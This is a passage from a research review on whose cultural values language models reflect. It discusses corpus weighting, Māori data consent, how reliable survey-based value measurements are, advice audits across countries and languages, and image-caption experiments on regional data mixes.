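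The regional charters partly answer this objection. They share the Universal Declaration's commitment to dignity and equality, although the African Charter puts more weight on collective rights, and the Arab and Southeast Asian documents put more on state sovereignty. *Exploring LGBTQ+ Bias in Generative AI Answers* (2024) also cites Jack Donnelly's argument that human rights arose from the social and economic changes of modernity, not from deep roots in Western culture. But governments adopted the charters, and many of their citizens give survey answers that conflict with them. Following the charter over the survey is therefore another choice about whose values count. The case for doing so seems strongest where a belief excuses harm to someone else. It is much weaker for national pride or the importance of God, two of the questions behind the cultural map, because people can answer either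 way without violating anyone's rights.

### Disagreement within countries

Weighting countries correctly would not settle how to weight the people in them. Wu and Bodhwani give an example with two groups of equal size, where 80% of one and 20% of the other choose some option. A model that swaps the two groups' views matches the national figure of 50% but is badly wrong about both groups.

Wightman and colleagues found that these differences are substantial in Europe. They scored how closely each person's answers matched each model's, from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.09 higher in Sweden than in Bulgaria, about 0.05 higher for Protestants than for Muslims, and about 0.04 higher for people who felt most comfortable on their income than for those who felt least comfortable. People with more education also scored higher. A person's country predicted their score about as well as 15 social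 characteristics combined, and the two together predicted it much better than either alone. On 21 questions about abstract personal values, country mattered much less for most models. A corpus could therefore have the right amount of Bulgarian text and still mostly reflect educated, financially comfortable Bulgarians.

Models may also exaggerate how much people in a country agree. In *Carefully Considering Culture*, Pothugunta and Lalor (2026) asked ten models to answer the World Values Survey for each of ten countries, using six prompts. They treated the 60 sets of answers for each country as 60 residents and measured how much of the variation a single shared outlook could explain. The models' answers were more uniform than people's in 10 of 12 subject areas on average for the five more ethnically diverse countries, and in 8 of 12 for the five less diverse ones. The size of the gap means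 little because ten models with six prompts are not a sample of any population, but its direction supports a concern in *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026) that a model can match a group's average by treating every member as the same typical person.

Dividing people into smaller groups helps only while there is enough data about each group. Suppose researchers divide 1,500 survey respondents by five age bands, two genders and four religions. An average group would have fewer than 40 people, and the random error in its measured support for a policy would be about 8 percentage points. A developer who used these figures as targets would be training the model partly on noise.

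### People and communities outside the corpus

A developer can reweight only text that exists. Counting a group's ten documents a hundred times each would raise its share of the corpus without adding any information about its views.

People who leave little digital record are not always badly represented, though. Wightman and colleagues found that Europeans who spend little or no time online and those who spend the most time online both matched the models better than average. Perhaps many of those who are rarely online share the views of neighbours who write online. That would be much less likely to help where hardly anyone is online.

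Some communities have many recordings of their language but do not want developers to take them. OpenAI trained Whisper, its speech recognition model, on 680,000 hours of audio from the web. According to Chandran (2023), in *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages*, this included 1,381 hours of te reo Māori, the Māori language. Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues (2023), in *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation*, objected on behalf of Papa Reo, a Māori language technology project. In a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2023), they asked where the developers of such models had got their Indigenous data, who had given them access, and "who gave them the right to create a derived work".

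They were not objecting to AI in general. Papa Reo is a project of Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster that had already helped build an automatic transcription tool for the language, according to The IBR's *Teaching the machines to speak*. The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future* reports that Te Hiku trains its models only on material contributed with full consent, and that contributors keep ownership. Te Hiku's licence forbids using the tools for discrimination or surveillance. *IKTRACE* (2026) reports that Te Hiku has also turned down companies' offers to buy its recordings, and links this to the CARE principles for Indigenous data: collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. The New Zealand government's *Māori data and AI guidance for business*, on data.govt.nz, also lists Māori authority among its guiding values.

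Collecting more Māori text from the web would make a corpus more representative, but it could override the wishes of the people the developer was trying to include. *Socially Responsible Data for Large Multilingual Language Models* (2024) suggests that developers carry out a human rights impact assessment for each language community whose data they plan to use. An assessment could reveal that a community objects, but the developer would still have to decide whether to respect the objection.

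Jiang, Liu and Sarkar (2026), in *Why Distributed LLM Post-Training and Decentralized Alignment Are Now Essential*, propose a technical way to reduce the conflict. Communities would keep their ranked answers on their own computers, train a copy of the model there, and share only the changes to the model, which a central server would average. This would give communities more control over their data, but not necessarily over what others do with the finished model. The averaging formula also weights each participant by how much data it has, so the groups with the most data would still have the most influence unless the developer changed the formula. A clinic with 1,000 ranked answers would count for 1% of the result if the other participants had 99,000 between them.

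### The reply from researchers who focus on data

Researchers who focus on data can accept that every mix implies a choice of weights, and reply that this makes the mix more important. A developer who trains on whatever the crawler collected has chosen to weight people by how much they publish online, and one who leaves a group out has given it a weight of zero. Post-training doesn't make these choices neutral. Kazeev and Phan observe that aligning a model to "aggregate preference" in practice means aligning it to whichever people the annotation budget covered.

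These researchers can also argue that nobody can bring out values that a model never learned. Wu and Bodhwani explain why this is so for systems that combine several models by taking a weighted average of their predictions. If every model gives a particular answer zero probability, the average is zero whatever the weights. Adjusting the weights can change how often the system gives the answers it can already produce, but it cannot add a missing one. Overton and steerable pluralism both have this limit, even though neither needs the corpus to have particular proportions.

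Ranked answers can have the same gap. Zhang and colleagues found that when models wrote four candidate replies to an everyday request, 60% to 80% of the sets contained no reply that leaned towards traditional values, or none that leaned towards survival values. People who would have preferred such a reply could not choose one, so training on their rankings could not teach the model what they wanted. Recruiting raters from more countries would not fix this by itself.

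But Zhang and colleagues do not think the models lacked knowledge of these values. When they asked one model to write four replies representing diverse values, the average share of sets with a traditional reply rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival-oriented reply rose from 30% to 53%. So for widely recorded values, the obstacle may be the model's default behaviour rather than a gap in its training data. The argument that values are missing from the data is more convincing for communities with very little text.

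People who disagree about the ideal weights can also agree on which way to change the mix. In the three-country example, the large country has 20% of the text, but it would have 33% if countries counted equally and 90% if people did. Adding more of its text would be an improvement by either standard. Arabic's share of Common Crawl is also far below both its share of the world's speakers and the share of countries where it is an official language. Disagreement over the weights becomes a serious obstacle in cases like the small country, which has 30% of the text. Its share is slightly too low if countries count equally and about thirty times too high if people do.

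## Are the measured values really there?

All four views try to explain a pattern that researchers found mostly by giving models questionnaires. If the answers depend more on the wording of the questions than on anything lasting in the model, there may be little to explain. For the pattern to be real, a model needs only a stable tendency to favour the same side when someone rewords the question, asks in another language or wants advice instead of a survey answer. It doesn't need beliefs or feelings. By that standard, there is fairly good evidence that models lean towards self-expression values, but little reason to trust the published position of any one model on the cultural map.

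### How far rewording moves a model

Nguyen and Ahmad gave the map's ten questions to twelve models: six from American companies, one from the French company Mistral, four from Chinese developers, and AceGPT, a Saudi-Chinese model for Arabic speakers. They asked each model every question under 30 instructions, which combined three tones (neutral, friendly and combative) with ten descriptions of the respondent. They then repeated each question under a single neutral instruction with ten random seeds, the numbers that determine which of the probable words a model picks.

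The ten models that they could place, including the four Chinese ones, all leaned towards self-expression but differed widely on the axis from traditional to secular-rational values. Four were in the traditional half, while two small Qwen models scored too high on secular-rational values to fit on the researchers' chart. The average of the ten was only 0.39 units from the position Tao and colleagues had reported. A position near Finland therefore describes their average much better than it describes most of the models.

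Changing the tone moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 units, more than half the distance between Finland and Jordan, but moved Qwen2.5-3B by only 0.1. On average, both the friendly and the combative tone moved models further towards self-expression and secular-rational values, so the neutral tone can't have caused their lean in that direction.

### The noise-to-signal ratio

To decide which answers are reliable enough to interpret, Nguyen and Ahmad calculate a ratio for each model and question:

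noise-to-signal ratio = (seed noise + wording noise) / spread between models.

For each question, seed noise is the standard deviation of a model's answers over the ten seeds, and wording noise is the standard deviation over the 30 instructions. The spread between models is the standard deviation of their average answers. If the ratio of noise to spread is above 1, asking a model once cannot reliably distinguish it from the average model.

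Suppose the seed noise is 0.2, the wording noise is 0.9 and the spread between models is 1.0. The ratio is 1.1, so the answer fails. Adding the two kinds of noise is a cautious choice, because independent errors partly cancel. The usual formula for independent errors is the root sum of squares, which gives

√(0.2² + 0.9²) / 1.0 = 0.92,

and the same answer passes.

By the stricter formula, noise exceeded signal in 49 of 117 model-question pairs, or 42%. Three other pairs had no ratio because of refusals. The root-sum-of-squares formula gives a ratio at least 71% as large, so the 14 pairs with ratios above 2 would still fail, but some of the other 35 might pass. Larger models were not always more reliable. GPT-4o failed on six of the ten questions, while the smaller GPT-4o mini failed on two. Nguyen and Ahmad suggest that GPT-4o may phrase its numerical answers in more ways, which their software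 could have misread as changes of answer.

The ratio also describes answers to a single wording, whereas each position on the map averages answers to ten. If the wordings have independent effects, averaging ten answers would reduce the noise in the example from 0.92 to about 0.29. But all ten wordings are neutral in tone, so averaging can't remove the effect of that tone. The shifts between tones are therefore a more serious problem for the map than the 49 failures.

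### Why a shared bias raises the ratio

The ratio divides the noise in a model's answers by the spread between models, so a model can fail even when its answers differ from people's by much more than the noise. Suppose twelve models all answer between 8 and 10 when asked how justifiable homosexuality is, and people in some country average 3. If the spread between the models is 0.5 and the combined noise in each model's answers is 0.6, every model fails with a ratio of 1.2, even though each is at least 5 points more permissive than the population average, a gap more than eight times the noise.

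If all models drifted towards the same values, their spread would shrink and more of them would fail. Both value centralisation and pure noise would therefore produce a high failure rate. The ratio helps researchers decide whether one model is more secular than another. To decide whether models differ from Jordanians, they should compare the noise with the distance between the models' answers and Jordanians' answers.

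Reliability on the homosexuality question varied between models. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Mistral-7B and Phi3-Mini answered 10, the maximum, every time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a different answer from its first under 25 of the 29 other instructions, though the difference was usually small (the standard deviation was 1.23 points). Slightly rewording a question can also affect its reliability. When the researchers asked about "the role of God" instead of how important God is, the God question went from fifth-noisiest to noisiest of the ten.

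Refusals are a separate problem. Llama 3.1 8B refused to answer questions about homosexuality and abortion whatever instruction it was given, and AceGPT always refused the question about national pride. These are among the questions that best separate countries, and safety training makes models more likely to decline them.

Nguyen and Ahmad use AceGPT to test the coverage view, that Arabic training text should move a model towards Arab countries. The test is weak because AceGPT refused to answer, and a refusal can't be placed on the map. When they filled in the missing answer with the midpoint of the scale, AceGPT landed nearest to East Asia and Eastern Europe, but they do not endorse that placement. They also describe the Arabic text as part of AceGPT's post-training, so the result provides little evidence about pretraining. The Chinese models are better evidence because they answered, but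 Nguyen and Ahmad asked every question in English, which may have brought out what those models learned from English text.

### Answer formats and the structure of opinion

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found similar instability in five of the best models then available. For 180 opinion questions, they reversed the order of the options or asked for the text of an option instead of its number. These changes often shifted answers by more than the standard deviation between countries' real answers, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

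Khan and colleagues also re-examined a claim from *Utility Engineering* that GPT-4o values lives in some countries above lives in others. That study had made the model choose between two options. When Khan and colleagues added a neutral option, GPT-4o picked it in every comparison between 11 countries, but a ranking reappeared when they removed it. They conclude that the way the question is asked largely creates such preferences. That seems a little too strong, because a forced choice can also reveal a weak preference that a neutral option hides. But people who ask a chatbot for advice rarely forbid it to be neutral, so the forced choice is a poor guide to the answers users get.

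The way a model generates its answer can matter even more. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, put 143 prompts from the World Values Survey to four small models. The study compared always picking the most probable next word with picking at random among the more probable words, as chatbots normally do. The table shows the average squared difference between Americans' answers and those of a Mistral model that reasoned before answering, with differences between countries for comparison.

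| Comparison | Average squared difference |
|---|---|
| United States and United Kingdom | 0.009 |
| Mistral and United States, random choice | 0.022 |
| Germany and Iran | 0.069 |
| Mistral and United States, most probable word | 0.188 |

In measured values, the same model was either about as close to Americans as some Western countries are to each other, or much further from them than Germans are from Iranians. Libovický found that a stable estimate of this difference needs about 100 random samples. Most of the earlier studies he lists used one to ten.

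He also tested whether a model's answers correlate with one another as people's do. For example, people who want religion to play a larger role in society may be more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický computed the correlation between every pair of questions and measured how much these correlations differed between groups. Pairs of countries differed by 0.64 to 0.95, but the models differed from people by 1.1 to 2.1, often because their answers were too closely linked. The Mistral setup that best matched Americans' average answers had a distance of 1.62. This is a deeper problem for the cultural map than noise, because the map's axes come from the correlations between people's answers. A model could have a stable position on the map without having the outlook that the position implies in a person.

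Some of the apparent narrowing may come from how models use answer scales. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of models that stand in for survey respondents, found that 27% of people's answers were at the ends of the scale, compared with only 2.4% of GPT-5.4 mini's. One model, Microsoft-Decision-1, answered most negated statements as if they were positive, and that misreading alone would make its opinions appear contradictory. Using a different questionnaire, *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models' answers for all countries were close together, near the middle of almost every scale. Avoiding extreme answers could produce that result whatever the models had learned about each country.

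### Asking for advice instead of survey answers

If a model shows the same lean in its advice as in its survey answers, the lean is less likely to be a product of the questionnaire. Advice is also closer to how people use chatbots, since users ask whether to leave their husbands more often than they ask for a rating of divorce from 1 to 10.

*Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* (Pourdavood, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 on 55 survey questions, chosen mainly because countries disagree about them. Claude's answers correlated most strongly with those of Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand, and the United States ranked 14th. On 40 of the 47 questions that Claude answered more than once, it gave the same answer in all five attempts. The wording was identical each time, so this test measures only random variation between runs, and it doesn't conflict with the later finding that Claude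 Sonnet 4.6 changes its answer when the wording changes. Pourdavood also removed the instruction that introduced the survey. Refusals rose from 15% to 44% of responses, but the scores on the 33 questions that Claude still answered hardly changed (correlation 0.98).

On 31 of the 47 questions, Claude's answer was outside the range of all 90 countries' averages, which Pourdavood describes as a position that no human population holds. This is partly an effect of comparing a single answer with averages. If 80% of a country's people choose 10 and the rest choose 5, the average is 9, so a model that answers 10 is above the country's average even though it agrees with most of its people. The result is good evidence that Claude is very permissive on these questions, but many individual people would give the same answers.

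Pourdavood then rewrote each question as a request for advice, such as one from a father whose son has just come out as gay. The advice reflected much the same values. Adding "I'm writing to you from" and one of 12 country names barely changed the advice. The average effect was about 0.11 standard deviations, and there was no significant shift for any country. Another copy of Claude scored the advice, but a person who scored 40 of the replies gave scores close to Claude's.

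In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) ran a broader audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The ten dilemmas included an arranged marriage, a career abroad that would mean leaving ageing parents, and a manager's bad decision. The prompts covered users in ten countries, sometimes in English and sometimes in the local language, and produced 840 responses. Two other language models scored each response from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist), and Jeripity Venkata subtracted a benchmark for the user's country, taken from the World Values Survey. On average, the responses were 0.76 points more individualist than the benchmark. The gap was 1.85 points for Nigeria and −0.43 for Japan, where the advice was more collectivist than the benchmark. He concludes that models hold an outdated stereotype of Japan.

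The benchmarks do not support these figures. The audit labels survey questions 45, 71 and 75 "divorce", "authority" and "gender", but the International Household Survey Network (IHSN) catalogue describes them differently. Question 45 is about greater respect for authority (IHSN, *World Values Survey*, 2024), question 71 is about confidence in the government (IHSN, *World Values Survey*, 2023, the entry for Cyprus), and question 75 is about confidence in universities (IHSN's entry for China). Six of the ten dilemmas rely on one of these three questions. Unless the audit misnumbered its questions, it compared advice about a wife's career with how much people trust universities.

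The scale of the benchmarks is also doubtful. Japan's benchmark is 5.00 on four dilemmas, which a national average could reach only if every respondent gave the same extreme answer. The audit probably rescaled the results so that the lowest and highest countries fell at the ends of each scale. Whatever the reason, no advice on those four dilemmas could count as too individualist for Japan. The table shows the models' scores and the benchmarks separately, using averages calculated from the audit's published figures.

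| Country | Average score of the advice | Average benchmark | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 3.91 | 2.05 | +1.9 |
| Russia | 3.96 | 2.76 | +1.2 |
| China | 3.65 | 2.50 | +1.2 |
| India | 3.04 | 2.22 | +0.8 |
| Japan | 3.68 | 4.11 | −0.4 |

The advice given to Nigerians and Japanese scored nearly the same, so about nine tenths of the difference between their gaps comes from the benchmarks. The Japanese reversal is therefore very weak evidence of a stereotype, and the overall figure of +0.76 has no clear meaning.

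In the audit, advice to users in each of the nine countries outside the United States scored above the midpoint of 3 for individualism on average, though only just in India. This fits the lean towards self-expression in the surveys. Adding "I am from Nigeria" to the English prompts lowered the average from 4.17 to 3.78, a larger change than Pourdavood found for any country. The difference might come from the models or from the scoring. Pourdavood's scorer placed the advice on the original survey scale, while the audit's scorers rated individualism directly. The audit's scorers also knew the user's country, which could have influenced them, and their scores correlated only moderately (0.575).

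### Differences between languages

A model with one fixed set of values would express them in every language. In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) asked eight models to give a percentage for each possible answer to 144 World Values Survey questions, then compared these percentages with people's real answers. Prompting in a country's language instead of English brought the models' answers closer to that country's in over 82% of 240 comparisons, which covered ten countries and three ways of prompting.

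The improvements were modest. For China, the average match rose from 0.812 in English to 0.837 in Chinese. Telling the models in English to answer as someone from China raised it about as much, to 0.836, and doing both raised it to 0.859. With GPT-5, the newest model in the test, naming the country raised the match from 0.835 to 0.895, and also switching to Chinese added almost nothing. Language seems to work mainly as a clue about whom to imitate, one that matters less when the prompt already names the country.

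Liu and colleagues also provide some independent support for the findings on Chinese models. When tested in English, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 matched the United States most closely, and China was among its six worst matches. This test used many more questions than the cultural map and a different way of collecting answers, so the map's ten questions are unlikely to be the only reason Chinese models look Western.

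Language had less consistent effects on advice. In Jeripity Venkata's audit, when the prompt named the country, using the local language instead of English made Claude's advice 0.14 points more collectivist and Gemini's 0.14 points more individualist. GPT-5.4 showed no significant difference. Both shifts are small on a five-point scale, and the evidence for each becomes borderline after correcting for tests on three models. The local-language prompts came from Google Translate, so some of the shifts may come from awkward or unusually formal wording.

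The largest study of real conversations is Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (July 2026). Anthropic sampled 309,815 conversations in which users gave Claude a subjective task, split equally among three Claude models and 20 languages. Claude marked which of 339 values, such as encouragement or accuracy, each reply expressed. The researchers adjusted for the task, the topic and the values that users expressed, then used a statistical method to reduce the 339 values to four axes. Claude leaned most towards warmth in Hindi and Arabic, and most towards rigour in English and Russian. So someone who asks for feedback on a business plan in Hindi might get a more encouraging reply than someone who asks in Russian.

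Warmth and rigour are matters of manner, so a model could be warmer in Hindi and still advise everyone to put their own career first. The study is good evidence that Claude behaves differently across languages, but it did not test whether its moral views differ or whether they match those of local people. The four axes also capture only 15% of the variation. According to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*, Anthropic checked the labels on 800 conversations translated into eight languages but could not rule out that Claude labels some languages differently. Anthropic does not know what causes the differences, but suggests that training for consistent values may work better in languages with more data. If so, uneven coverage would cause variation between languages as well as a common default.

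### What would settle the question

These studies are hard to combine because they rarely test the same model. Even the survey and advice experiments on Claude used three different models, Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6. When their results disagree, the cause could be the method or the model.

A better study would give a set of models a long survey in many wordings and tones, then ask them for advice on dilemmas about the same issues. It would do both in several languages, with prompts written by native speakers. People in each country would advise on the same dilemmas, so the models could be compared with them directly instead of with the audit's doubtful benchmarks. Human raters would score all the advice without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

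If the models with the most self-expressive survey answers also gave the most individualist advice, in Arabic and Chinese as well as in English, questionnaire wording could not explain the pattern. On present evidence, the most likely result seems to be that the ranking of models changes from one method to another but every model stays more individualist than local people. That would mean the shared lean toward individualism is real but the positions of individual models are mostly noise. If models were more individualist than local people in surveys but not in their advice, the survey results would be a poor guide to the values users actually encounter.

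## Does changing the data mix change the model? Evidence from images

Even if the shared lean towards individualism is real, the training data may not be its cause. Nobody seems to have trained the same language model on two regional mixes and compared the resulting values. Researchers have run similar experiments on models that match pictures with captions, and changing the mix clearly changed what those models recognised. These experiments did not measure values, so they support the coverage view mainly by analogy.

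### How image-caption models work

These models have two parts. An image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, and a text encoder does the same for a caption. The training data is a set of pictures from the web with the text that appeared beside them. SigLIP, the Google design used in both of the main experiments below, estimates the probability that a picture and a caption belong together as

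p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(t × s − b))),

where s is the similarity of the two lists of numbers, and t and b are constants that the model learns. Training raises p for true pairs and lowers it for mismatched ones.

To classify a picture, researchers write a caption for each possible answer, and the model picks the caption most similar to the picture. If a kind of object was rare in the training data, the model will often mistake it for a similar object that was more common. *No Filter* (Pouget, Beyer and colleagues, 2024) describes a model trained only on English captions that mistook the Milad Tower in Tehran for the CN Tower in Toronto, and the cathedral in São Paulo for a basilica in Montreal. These mistakes are a rough visual counterpart of a language model's default answers.

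### Where the pictures come from

Image datasets are about as uneven as text. *Where Do Images Come From?* (Basu, Bahl and colleagues, 2026) studied English captions that mentioned any of 20 common things, such as houses, roads and wedding dresses, in three public datasets. A language model found the place names in each caption and matched them to countries, and a classifier removed pictures that did not show the thing mentioned. The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada accounted for 48.0% of the pictures that could be located, African countries for 3.8% and South American countries for 1.8%.

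A country's number of pictures closely tracked the size of its economy (rank correlation 0.82). In the largest of the three datasets, the correlations with population, income per head and number of internet users were much weaker (0.22 to 0.34). For values, by contrast, Qi and colleagues found that income per head predicted how well GPT-3.5 matched a country's values. A small rich country would have few pictures but a good match, so the number of pictures is probably a poor guide to whose values a model expresses.

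These shares also leave out the 55% to 58% of English captions that named no place, and people may be less likely to name a place when they photograph their own home. A place name also doesn't identify who took the picture. A British tourist's photograph of Nairobi counts as Kenyan, so the share of pictures taken by Africans could be lower than 3.8%.

Captions in languages other than English mentioned different places. For example, South American countries accounted for 26.4% of the places in Spanish captions. A developer who keeps only English captions, as many have done, therefore also removes most of the pictures of some regions.

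More pictures of a country did not always mean more varied ones. Basu and colleagues measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct pictures a collection effectively contains:

score = exp(−sum of λᵢ log λᵢ).

The λᵢ are the eigenvalues of a table of similarities between the pictures, scaled to add up to 1. If half of a collection is copies of one picture and the other half is copies of a completely different one, the two nonzero eigenvalues are both 0.5 and the score is 2. If the split is 90 to 10, the score is 1.4, however many copies there are. The rank correlation between a country's number of pictures and their variety was 0.54 on average. Norway had more pictures than Mexico but less variety. Its pictures were mostly of mountains, bridges and scenic views, while Mexico's covered more subjects, including police and migrants.

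A model can also lose variety that its training data contains. The researchers asked Stable Diffusion v1.3, an old image generator trained on one of these datasets, for pictures of each thing in each country. Real pictures were 2.7 times as varied as the generated ones. For example, the generated cars in India were typically old and battered, while the real photographs showed many kinds of car. The prompts were shorter and plainer than most real captions, which may explain part of the difference.

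### Speech and video

Longpre and colleagues audited nearly 4,000 public datasets of text, speech and video, but not still images. The table shows how the regional mix differs between the three, giving the percentage of data from organisations based on each continent. The text is post-training data.

| Data | Africa | Asia | Europe | North America | Oceania | South America |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
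| Text (tokens) | 0.0 | 6.1 | 55.4 | 38.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Speech (hours) | 0.1 | 38.8 | 18.8 | 42.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Video (hours) | 0.0 | 23.1 | 22.0 | 38.2 | 16.7 | 0.1 |

Speech and video are less concentrated than text. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every country contributes equally and approaches 1 when one country contributes everything, is 0.92 for text, 0.86 for speech and 0.74 for video. But a few large projects can strongly affect these figures. For example, most of Asia's share of speech comes from one dataset, YODAS. African organisations made 3.6% of the speech datasets but contributed only 0.1% of the hours, so their datasets must be much smaller than average.

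About 70% of both the speech and the video comes from YouTube. Datasets compiled in Asia and America may therefore draw on the same uploads, and the location of the organisations may matter less than who posts on YouTube, though the audit did not measure this.

### One model, English or worldwide captions

Pouget and colleagues ran the cleanest test of whether the regional mix matters, training the same SigLIP model on three versions of a large web dataset. The first had only pictures with English captions. The second had pictures from around the world with captions in any language, and the third had those same pictures with all captions machine-translated into English. Every model processed 10 billion image-caption pairs. The researchers trained on each version three times from different random starting points to separate the effect of the data from chance.

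The table gives average accuracy as a percentage. Dollar Street is a set of photographs of household items from 63 countries. ImageNet and COCO are standard tests of mostly Western pictures.

| Test | English only | Worldwide, original captions | Worldwide, translated captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming landmarks | 43.8 | 46.2 | 49.5 |
| Naming household items (Dollar Street) | 48.5 | 48.8 | 50.0 |
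| Naming a photograph's country (GeoDE) | 23.2 | 37.1 | 36.5 |
| Naming objects (ImageNet) | 70.4 | 66.8 | 68.2 |
| Matching pictures to captions (COCO) | 59.3 | 55.8 | 54.0 |

The model trained on worldwide pictures and translated captions did better than the English-only model on the first three tests and worse on the last two. All five differences were statistically significant. A developer who looked only at ImageNet and COCO would conclude that English-only data is better, which may be why using it became common.

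The translated version helps to separate the effect of the pictures from the effect of the languages. The landmark test uses English names, which favours models trained on English captions. The country test uses only the image encoder, and on it the two worldwide versions did about equally well, both far ahead of the English-only model. Most of that gain must come from the pictures, because the translated version achieved it with only English captions.

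The accuracy gap between rich and poor households also shrank. The English-only model correctly named 62.4% of items from households in the highest income group (roughly $2,000 a month or more), but only 29.9% from households with under $200 a month. With worldwide pictures and translated captions, this gap fell from 32.5 points to 27.4. Accuracy rose most for the poorer households, but it fell on pictures from North America and Europe, so some of the narrowing may have come from doing worse on rich households.

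The experiment changed more than the regional mix. The English pairs are a subset of the worldwide ones, so the English-only models were probably trained on fewer distinct pictures, repeated more often. Repetition might explain part of their poor performance on landmarks, but it can't easily explain why they did better on ImageNet, so the mix itself almost certainly matters.

Worldwide data did not help everyone equally, either. On pictures of concepts chosen by native speakers of five languages, accuracy improved for Indonesian, Turkish and Mandarin but stayed about the same for Tamil and Swahili. On a widely used test with captions in 36 languages, the three versions did not differ significantly when the captions were in English. But a test that covers many languages may not cover many ways of life. Many of this test's pictures from non-Western countries looked like tourists' photographs,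 and 12 of the 100 from the Arab world showed cars.

### Whether the order of the data matters

Pouget and colleagues also switched some models from one dataset to the other partway through training. They concluded that developers should train on worldwide data first and English data later, because the reverse order gave a worse balance between the two kinds of test. The table compares accuracy on landmarks and ImageNet. "Worldwide" means the version with translated captions.

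| Training data | Landmarks | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| English only | 43.8 | 70.4 |
| Worldwide only | 49.5 | 68.2 |
| Worldwide, then English for the last sixth | 45.9 | 70.3 |
| English, then worldwide for the last sixth | 46.2 | 68.5 |
| English, then worldwide for the last third | 49.2 | 68.4 |
| Five parts English to one part worldwide throughout | 46.4 | 70.3 |
| Equal parts throughout | 48.3 | 69.7 |

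A model trained on worldwide data and then English data kept full accuracy on ImageNet and a small advantage on landmarks. A model trained in the reverse order lost accuracy on ImageNet, but it caught up on landmarks, reaching 49.2%, when the last third of training used worldwide data. Training on English data first therefore did not permanently prevent the model from learning about other places. Mixing the two datasets throughout training worked at least as well as any order, though it costs more for a developer who already has a trained model.

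The more important result for the dispute about fine-tuning is that switching to English pairs for the final sixth of training erased nearly two thirds of the gain that worldwide data had brought on landmarks. This fits the view that late training can override much of what a model learned earlier, but does not test it directly. The late stage here was more of the same training on a large dataset, whereas post-training teaches a language model a different task with far less data.

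### More data in the same proportions

In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025), Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues at Google DeepMind then tested how much quantity alone can help. They collected 100 billion image-caption pairs without filtering for language or quality, and took random samples of 10 billion and 1 billion. They trained each model on 100 billion examples, counting repeats, so a model trained on the 10-billion sample went through each pair about ten times.

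A large model trained on the full dataset could name the country of 41.7% of the Dollar Street photographs after seeing ten examples per country, compared with 35.9% for one trained on the 10-billion sample. Scores on the cultural tests as a group improved significantly, while scores on the standard Western tests did not.

Because the smaller datasets were random samples, each region's share stayed about the same, and only the number of distinct examples changed. The experiment therefore tests the effect of scarcity rather than imbalance. Telugu made up 0.036% of the pairs, or about 3.6 million in the smaller sample and 36 million in the full dataset. The largest model's accuracy at finding the right Telugu caption for a picture rose from 26.9% to 34.7%. Māori made up only about 0.001%, or roughly a million pairs even in the full dataset, and accuracy stayed at about 1%. For very small languages,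 collecting more of the web in the same proportions may never provide enough examples.

### Filtering and rebalancing at that scale

To test quality filtering, Wang and colleagues used CLIP, an earlier image-caption model from OpenAI, to choose 5 billion English pairs in which the caption matched the picture well. They compared these with a random sample of 5 billion English pairs. Filtering lowered the average error on Western tests from 23.2% to 22.1% but raised it on cultural tests from 49.5% to 55.0%. With a second filter, which the researchers trained on multilingual web data, the cultural error was even higher, at 61.8%.

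The filters mainly damaged the models' ability to tell where a photograph came from. Accuracy in naming the country of a GeoDE photograph fell from 31% to 22% with the CLIP filter and to 13% with the second filter. Yet the second filter slightly improved the naming of household items, for poor households as well as rich ones. This may be because such filters favour captions that literally describe an object. A picture captioned "Sunday at my aunt's" would probably score badly, though it may show a lot about where and how the aunt lives.

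This is stronger evidence of harm than the studies of text filters provide. The comparison sample was also in English, so the loss from the CLIP filter must come from which English pairs it kept, not from the removal of other languages.

Finally, the researchers took seven languages that together made up 0.8% of the full dataset and raised the share of each to 1%, leaving the rest of the mix as it was. The table shows how often a large model found the right picture for a caption among 3,600.

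| Language | Increase in share | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 4 times | 20.0% | 20.8% |
| Hebrew | 4 times | 45.9% | 48.4% |
| Bengali | 9 times | 22.7% | 26.7% |
| Filipino | 9 times | 16.3% | 25.1% |
| Swahili | 22 times | 10.4% | 21.8% |
| Telugu | 28 times | 17.0% | 19.9% |
| Māori | about 1,000 times | 0.4% | 3.8% |

Averaged over both directions of matching, the error for these languages fell from 75.0% to 70.1%, while the error for the other languages in the test rose only from 45.4% to 45.8%. So rebalancing helped the smaller languages and barely hurt the larger ones. But its benefits were limited in Māori, where the model still failed on 96% of captions after training on the same million or so pairs about a thousand times each.

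Rebalancing languages improved results on the cultural tests much less. Their average error fell from 44.0% to 43.3% with the full dataset, but rose slightly with each of the smaller samples. Repeating Swahili captions evidently teaches a model more about Swahili than about life in East Africa. A developer who rebalanced a text corpus by language might similarly see large gains in fluency but only small cultural changes.

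### From recognition to values

All of these tests measure knowledge, not values, and Pouget and colleagues explicitly distinguish their subject from social stereotypes. Image-caption models also cannot write advice, and neither experiment gave the models anything like a chatbot's post-training.

Associations between words and groups of people are closer to values. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) used trained classifiers to label the apparent gender and ethnicity of about 200 million people pictured in LAION-400M, a public image-caption dataset. Among people in pictures whose captions contained crime-related words, the share labelled as Middle Eastern was about three times as high as in the whole dataset, and the share labelled as Black was about one and a half times as high.

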